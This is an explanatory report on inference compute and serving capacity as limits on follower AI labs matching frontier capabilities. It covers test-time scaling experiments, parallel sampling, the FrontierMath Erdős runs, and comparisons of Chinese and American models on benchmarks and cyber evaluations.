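# Inference compute and serving capacity as limits on matching frontier AI capability

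## What inference compute is, and two ways to match a capability

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, as opposed to training it. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power to train them. More recently, they have found that a model does better on hard problems when it runs for longer on each one, and some of the strongest results in mathematics, programming and computer security now depend on large amounts of inference compute.

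Companies differ widely in how much inference compute they have. The frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable at a given date, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have very large numbers of specialised AI chips. A follower is a developer that reaches a given capability later, usually with fewer chips. If a capability requires a lot of inference compute, a shortage of chips might keep a follower from offering it to customers, or even from reaching it. Chinese laboratories are the main case of followers facing such a shortage, because the United States restricts which chips they can buy.

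### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Inference is the process of running the finished model. Each time someone uses it, chips compute an answer from the user's text and the model's weights.

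Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generate an answer one token at a time. Providers also measure and price usage in tokens. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the keynote of its developer conference in May, puts usage across the company's products at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. A reasoning system generates a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. Chips must compute every token of that chain, including those users do not read.

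A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, while inference takes chip time and money at every use. The Indian business newspaper Mint wrote in mid-2025 that a company can earn back the cost of training over the model's lifetime, but cannot later recover money it loses on inference.

Training and inference overlap, because developers also run models to train better ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI ran its reasoning model o1 many times to generate training data for the next one, o3. A shortage of inference compute can therefore slow the development of new models as well as the use of existing ones.

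### Three uses of inference compute

Test-time scaling means raising a model's performance on a task by using more inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between serial and parallel test-time scaling.

Serial scaling puts the extra compute into one longer attempt. The model reasons at length, runs programs or other tools, examines the results and revises its work. Testers usually set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use on one attempt. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits for the same tests. Attempts that long exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so their software replaced earlier parts of the record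 with a summary the model had written, then let the model continue.

Parallel sampling uses the extra compute to make many independent attempts, from which a person or a program chooses one answer. If a program can check the results, as when computer code must pass a set of tests, one success in a hundred attempts is enough. Without such a check, a correct answer may go unrecognised among the wrong ones. The separate attempts can all run at once if there are enough chips, whereas a single long attempt takes time because each token depends on those before it.

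The remaining use is serving, which means running the same model for many users or for many agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps). This depends on serving capacity, the number of tokens that a provider can deliver per second to all its users at an acceptable speed. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce in a day and divides that by the number a human worker gets through in reading, thinking and writing. The result is about 7 million "digital workers" for the kinds of task that the models could already do.

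### Match in demonstration and match in service

A follower matches a frontier capability in demonstration when its model reaches the same result in a test, at whatever cost and speed. It matches the capability in service when it offers that result to many users with comparable speed, reliability and price.

A company can match a frontier model on tests without having enough computing power to serve its own model to everyone who wants it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to Mint, the model outperformed an OpenAI model on coding tests and an Anthropic model on tests of science knowledge. A few days after the release, Moonshot acknowledged that the service was very slow. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that the company paused new subscriptions for lack of computing power when it released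 Kimi K3 a year later.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains the difference with a factory analogy. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many, and each costs more to make. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still concentrate enough on one project to produce a competitive model. It runs short of compute when it tries to support many laboratories, train many models at once and serve them all to many users.

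Which kind of match matters depends on the concern. RAND's concern is economic and strategic. The amount of work that AI systems do across an economy is decisive there, so the relevant match is in service. Ord considers an actor who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as acquiring information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That actor has no customers to serve, so a match in demonstration would be enough.

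Ord points out that current techniques for inference scaling often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute brings no improvement without further research and engineering. A follower whose model levels off below the frontier result needs a better model. There are also intermediate cases, in which a provider offers an expensive capability to a small number of customers. By Ord's figures, OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

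### Tasks, tokens and compute

A simple relation connects tests and services:

compute needed = number of tasks × tokens per task × compute per token

The last factor depends mainly on the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter that the model uses. It also counts the operations for attention, the step that relates a token to the text before it, which takes more operations as the text grows longer. A model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token before attention. This count leaves out the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory, but it is good enough to show the scale of the difference.

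In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, each model made ten attempts at each of 398 tasks. If every attempt had used its whole token budget, one model would have used about 55 billion tokens. Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second, so the entire experiment for one model amounts to at most about 46 seconds of Google's traffic. A test that is large by the standards of the field is therefore very small compared with a large service. The comparison is rough, because the models behind Google's figure differ in size and a token from a small model takes much less compute.

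With a fixed number of chips, using more tokens per task means completing fewer tasks. If a provider's chips can process 100 billion tokens a day, they can handle 10 million tasks a day at 10,000 tokens each. If each task takes 1 million tokens, a hundred times as many, the same chips can handle only 100,000 tasks a day. Ord makes the same calculation for the launch of a new model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. If the model gets its performance from a hundredfold increase in inference compute, the developer can at first apply it to only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training. This is equivalent to running just as many copies, each a hundred times slower.

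This calculation underlies the view that inference-heavy capabilities favour whoever has the most chips, but it assumes that every task needs the larger amount of compute. Ord notes that a provider can fit the compute to the task, using perhaps a thousand times more for a hard mathematical problem than for a simple request. If one task in a hundred needs a hundred times as much compute and the rest need no more than before, total demand roughly doubles, which is a far smaller burden for a follower. Agents that work for hours on every assignment would push demand back towards a hundredfold increase.

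### Who the followers are

Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are the followers with the strongest models. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan named three limits on their computing power: US export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and much less capital than their American rivals. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 also requires licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

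Smaller developers in other countries are followers too, though for most of them the main limit is money. They can generally buy or rent the best chips, but the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would also have to pay to run a large service. More investment would let a small European company serve more users, whereas a Chinese laboratory with the same money might find no supplier allowed to sell it those chips.

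Followers can reduce their need for compute. Chan describes their heavy reliance on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. This lowers the compute per token, the last factor in the relation above. Two other practices, publishing weights and distillation, change who has to supply the compute or how much a task requires.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download, use and modify. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that people can therefore run the model outside the developer's own application. A laboratory without enough chips to serve all its users can thus leave part of the work to outside hosts, including American ones that are free to buy Nvidia's chips. Running the model still costs money, however. Ord argues that if open-weight models came to need vast amounts of inference, they would be much less attractive to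 users than equally capable models that owed their performance to pre-training.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". It is cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Because it requires an existing teacher, it helps a follower catch up but does not directly advance the frontier. Frontier developers try to prevent it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times. Moonshot, one of the developers named, has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

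A developer can also distil its own model to reduce the number of tokens it needs per task. It runs the model at great length on many problems, then trains a second model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to master the board game Go by repeating this cycle. The final network was rated 3,055 on its own, a professional standard, and 5,185 when it could search through possible moves before each turn. Training had therefore moved much of the benefit of search into the weights, but a large part still depended on compute during play. Go is a closed game with a clear winner, and Ord wrote in October 2025 that laboratories had not been seen to use the full cycle successfully on language models.

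### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether limited inference compute keeps followers from matching the frontier:

- Controlled tests run the same model at different token budgets and can show how much performance the extra compute buys.
- Comparisons of follower and frontier models can show whether a follower has achieved a match in demonstration, and how long it took.
- Theory and price data can show how quickly an expensive result becomes cheap, and so how long an advantage in test-time compute may last.
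- Engineering measurements can show how many tokens per second a given set of chips delivers with a given model.
- Chip counts can set an upper limit on a developer's or a country's computing power, though not how much of it goes to inference.
- The record of live services can show whether users get the speed, reliability and price that a match in service requires.
- Accounts from inside laboratories can show how developers divide scarce chips between customers, research and training, as far as one trusts the people giving them.

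## Controlled tests of how much extra inference compute buys

In a controlled test of inference compute, the model's weights stay fixed while the token budget changes, so any difference in score comes from the compute and not from better training. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the broadest such test in June 2026.

### The experiment of June 2026

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They tested no Chinese models, so the results describe how frontier models use extra compute and apply to followers only by analogy.

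The models worked on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects.
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems, with tools for running calculations.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 specialist questions from many disciplines, without tools.
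- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, also without tools.

Programs checked the answers on the first three. A small language model graded the other two.

The study also drew on two sets of computer-security tests with a partly different group of models. The first consists of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models attempted these with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The second, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company network, divided into 32 steps. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens. These results come from earlier work, including AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the company Irregular.

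In the main experiment, all six models ran in the same software, which had the model repeatedly reason, use a tool and read the result. The software began replacing earlier text with summaries at 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and after each one the software sent a standard message inviting it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The software ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

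Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned.

For each attempt, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of one million tokens is the share of attempts with a correct submission within the first million, so one long attempt also gives a result for every smaller budget.

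### Gains from larger budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that other testers usually allow and the enlarged one. Where usual budgets vary, the table uses the top of the range. The last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Enlarged budget | Increase | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase (calculated) |
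|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra compute produced smaller gains on software work than on mathematics and specialist questions, and much of that difference comes from the starting budgets. Testers already allow millions of tokens on the two software benchmarks, so the enlarged budget was less than double the usual one. On TerminalBench the gain per tenfold increase is close to that on FrontierMath, though an estimate from such a small increase is rough. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* uses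 a lower baseline and reports an improvement of about 25 percent on the software benchmarks between one and ten million tokens.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large barely raised them. A model that lacks a piece of medical knowledge may not find it by reasoning for longer. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the software or the grading may have hidden a gain.

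The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because, with only 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 extra tasks per model. Models also differed widely, with a spread around the average of 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains. The 12 problems are public, so some may have been in newer models' training data.

To see whether larger budgets would help, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast scores were rising over the last doubling of the budget before the limit. They called growth weak if it fell below one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8 percent of the security tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI found that models finished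 The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens.

Large budgets of this kind may reflect larger tasks rather than more compute used on a task of a given size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two reasons for higher token use. A larger task would also cost more if a person did it, so the model's cost can stay constant as a share of the human cost. Redwood Research expects cost to grow roughly in line with task length up to a point that depends on the model's ability, after which each improvement takes disproportionately more compute. Its graphs illustrate this with invented data, so the shape of the curve is a hypothesis. If it is right, a follower with a weaker model would reach that point on shorter tasks.

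### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models scored higher at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. They also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

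A higher score can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves old ones with fewer tokens, or fails less often on tasks it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a threshold that excludes a single lucky success.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
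- Reliability is the share of its attempts at such a task that succeed.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within a model's reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and rose by about 60 points on FrontierMath.

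Efficiency gains were less even. The estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on capture-the-flag tasks, half as many on HealthBench and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, the two benchmarks where larger budgets had added the most points. Each model's estimate covers only the tasks it could solve, and newer models solve harder ones. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks every model could solve, the reduction on capture-the-flag tasks was smaller but remained.

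A larger token budget therefore improves a better model's performance more. A follower that is a generation behind cannot count on closing the gap by running its model for longer, because the weaker model's performance may level off first. A test with a small budget can also make an old and a new model look closer in capability than they are, since part of the newer model's advantage appears only after millions of tokens.

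### Repeated submission and feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the best level reached later, the average success rate rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Telling the model whether its answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Models often submitted a series of short answers on this benchmark, and reaching 90 percent of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions. With feedback, a model can try plausible answers until the software accepts one. Users usually cannot give a model this feedback on a hard question, because they would need to know the answer already. Programmers can often approximate it by running tests,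 but on SWE-Bench Pro feedback raised the gain only from 12.7 to 16.0 points. On the remaining three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success.

Even the scores without feedback somewhat overstate the models' performance, because they count an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

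Most attempts ended before the tokens ran out. Without feedback, 94 percent of attempts on FrontierMath stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer, and 6 percent used the whole budget. About a third used the whole budget on TerminalBench. For most of these tasks, more tokens alone would not have helped, because the model had stopped producing new ideas. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple software, and they present their results as a lower limit on what extra compute can achieve. Better software might direct a model to approaches it had not tried.

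### How parallel sampling works

In parallel sampling, a developer gives a model the same problem k times and then selects one answer. The model chooses its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. This avoids one weakness of a single long attempt, in which the model can remain stuck on an early mistake.

The result depends on coverage and precision. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of the k attempts is correct. Precision is how often the selection step finds a correct answer among the attempts. Coverage is the upper limit on the share of problems the system can solve, and the system reaches it only if the selection step picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

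If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of success and 300 attempts give 95 percent. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly because its problems vary widely in difficulty. Those left after the easier ones are solved may need thousands of attempts each.

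Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this growth with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k without rerunning the experiment for each k, they generated one large set of attempts per problem and calculated how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

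For most models and tasks, coverage approximately followed the formula

log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are both negative numbers fitted to the data. With one attempt, k^b equals 1, so a is the logarithm of the model's ordinary success rate. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100 percent. The value of b determines how quickly this happens.

In one of their results, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 15.9 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek results has b at about −0.21. It gives 32 percent for 10 attempts, 50 percent for 100 and, if it continued to hold, 65 percent for 1,000. Reaching 90 percent would take nearly 900,000. Each early tenfold increase adds about 15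 points, but the last part of the benchmark requires far more attempts, which also affects how long a lead in compute can last.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive a similar pattern from theory in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. They model reasoning as a partly random path through a network of learned skills, which implies that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

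Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A weaker model had to multiply its attempts by about the same factor as a stronger one to improve its coverage by the same amount. Within limits, many attempts by a weak model can therefore replace one by a strong model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. With the same software, one attempt per problem by GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. The DeepSeek figure counts a problem as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests, so a user would need tests of similar quality to get the same benefit.

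The formula fails when a model has no realistic chance of solving a problem. Pythia, a family of small models with little training on code, solved none of the programming problems in one benchmark after 10,000 attempts at each. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a similar check from October 2025, in which Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems picked at random from those it had not solved in earlier runs. GPT-5 solved none of them. Later models solved harder FrontierMath problems in the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, which suggests that a better model can succeed where more attempts by an older one fail.

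### Why selection needs a reliable check

Coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. Programs can check code and formal proofs, but ordinary mathematics questions often have no such check. Brown and colleagues used these questions to compare common ways of choosing an answer.

A majority vote picks the most common answer. Another method picks the answer scored highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. The researchers tested both methods and a combination of the two on attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, at problems from the MATH benchmark. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. The largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. With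 a hundred times as much compute, the model solved many more problems at least once, but the selection methods missed most of the additional correct answers.

A majority vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 1 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time. In 10,000 attempts, it will give the correct answer about 100 times and that wrong answer about 3,000 times. The vote chooses the wrong answer, and more attempts make that outcome more certain. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but more attempts also produce more wrong answers that it might score too highly.

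Better checking may recover some of this loss. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on an easier mathematics benchmark and found that more than 90 percent were logically sound, so the reasoning contained evidence that a better checker could use. Their selection methods date from 2024, and current models that check one another's work may do better than the Llama figures suggest.

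Automatic tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, the tests could give different results on the same code. Of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. A test that accepts incorrect code does more damage as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt is another chance for a bad solution to pass.

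### One long attempt or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one attempt with dividing it equally among ten. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so the comparison assumes that a developer could always identify a successful attempt when there was one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better | Answers checked by |
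|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens | Program |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | Program |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | Program |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 | Language model |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 | Language model |

Dividing the budget among several attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. On work that builds up over many steps, ten attempts had an advantage only near the maximum budget, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. The practical value of parallel sampling is limited because the large gains came on the two benchmarks where a user would normally have no reliable way to pick the correct answer. On tasks that a program can check, the gains were about 3 to 6 points.

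Newer models also benefited less from splitting the budget into several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one at the maximum budget. They had become better at using a long attempt, so independent restarts added less. The pattern is weak, with only 12 tasks and six models, but the benefit fell with release date on all five benchmarks.

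Another comparison increases total compute instead of dividing a fixed amount. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports ten full runs of GPT-5.4 on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Across the ten runs, the model solved 38 percent of the problems at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version, also scored 38 percent. Someone with a reliable way to check answers could match the Pro version's score by running the ordinary model ten times.

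### Open problems at a fixed price

Most of these tests use problems with known answers, but Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom applied a fixed budget to unsolved ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 conjectures, nearly all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. Bloom chose difficult, interesting problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

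The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This almost completely solves the selection problem but takes more compute. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of the added length came from a known result that the Lean library did not yet contain. A model might therefore fail the test even if it finds a correct argument.

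In the main run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved more than Sol even though its tokens cost about twice as much, so the $300 limit bought about half as many.

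An accounting error gives some indication of what a larger budget would have done. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for its tokens at Sol's lower rates. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score. The display also overstated how much money Astra had left under the intended limit, which may have affected how the model planned its work.

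They then made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and varying the software. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the main run at roughly $20,000, so about eleven times the spending raised the number of solutions from two to five.

The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2 percent of the total. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, and another in all four. It solved two others in only one of three attempts each. The most expensive success cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Most of the other 98 percent went on attempts that found nothing, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that the model never solved. The expense comes mainly from not knowing beforehand which problems the model can solve.

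A well-funded follower could afford sums of this size to repeat the experiment, but it would also need a good enough model. Four recent frontier models were not good enough with a budget of $300. Epoch AI did not test those four with the larger budgets, so it is unknown whether more compute would have let them find any of the five solutions. The additional attempts also do not reliably show how the number of solutions changes with spending, because budgets, software and the number of tries all varied.

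By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Crediting the increase to larger budgets would require knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost. In its September announcement, Epoch AI noted that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results.

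## How follower and frontier models compare in tests

If a shortage of inference compute keeps followers from matching the frontier, they should be further behind on tasks that take many tokens than on tasks a model can finish in a few thousand. Testers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a follower's model that performs equally well. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so these estimates also show roughly how far behind Chinese followers are.

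### Lags on broad sets of tests

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date.

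Epoch AI's index can support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how the lag is measured. The four-month figure uses a lenient standard, which requires only that the frontier model be "not significantly better" than the open one. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. The lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's own estimate to be higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the frontier since September 2024.

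Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

Government testers found longer lags on their own sets of benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, using nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

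An overall lag does not show whether followers have particular trouble with long tasks. CAISI's scores on single benchmarks, in percent, say more about this:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
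| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known flaws in a browser engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The Chinese models match Opus 4.8 on short questions but are well behind on work that takes many steps. A weakness in long attempts would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The mathematics scores are too close to 100 percent to show a gap. PortBench is private, so developers could not tune their models to it. But ExploitBench is public and also shows a wide gap, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

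Followers can also lag far behind on tasks that do not obviously reward long attempts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test in which models interpret 60 photographs of furniture assembly. That is as long as the lags on the hardest security tests.

### Security tests at equal token budgets

The most direct evidence comes from computer security, where AISI gave Chinese and American models the same token budgets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months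 older. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would make its lag somewhat longer.

AISI also ran its full set of 96 narrow tasks with 50 million tokens per task. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. If the Chinese models' scores had levelled off much earlier than the American ones, a budget twenty times as large should have left them matching older models. AISI mentions this result only in a footnote, without scores, but it is evidence against the idea that followers fall behind as budgets grow.

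The results on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, point the other way. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in security even at its release. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations, though the others gave broadly similar results.

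A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on the same network with the same limit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The best American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

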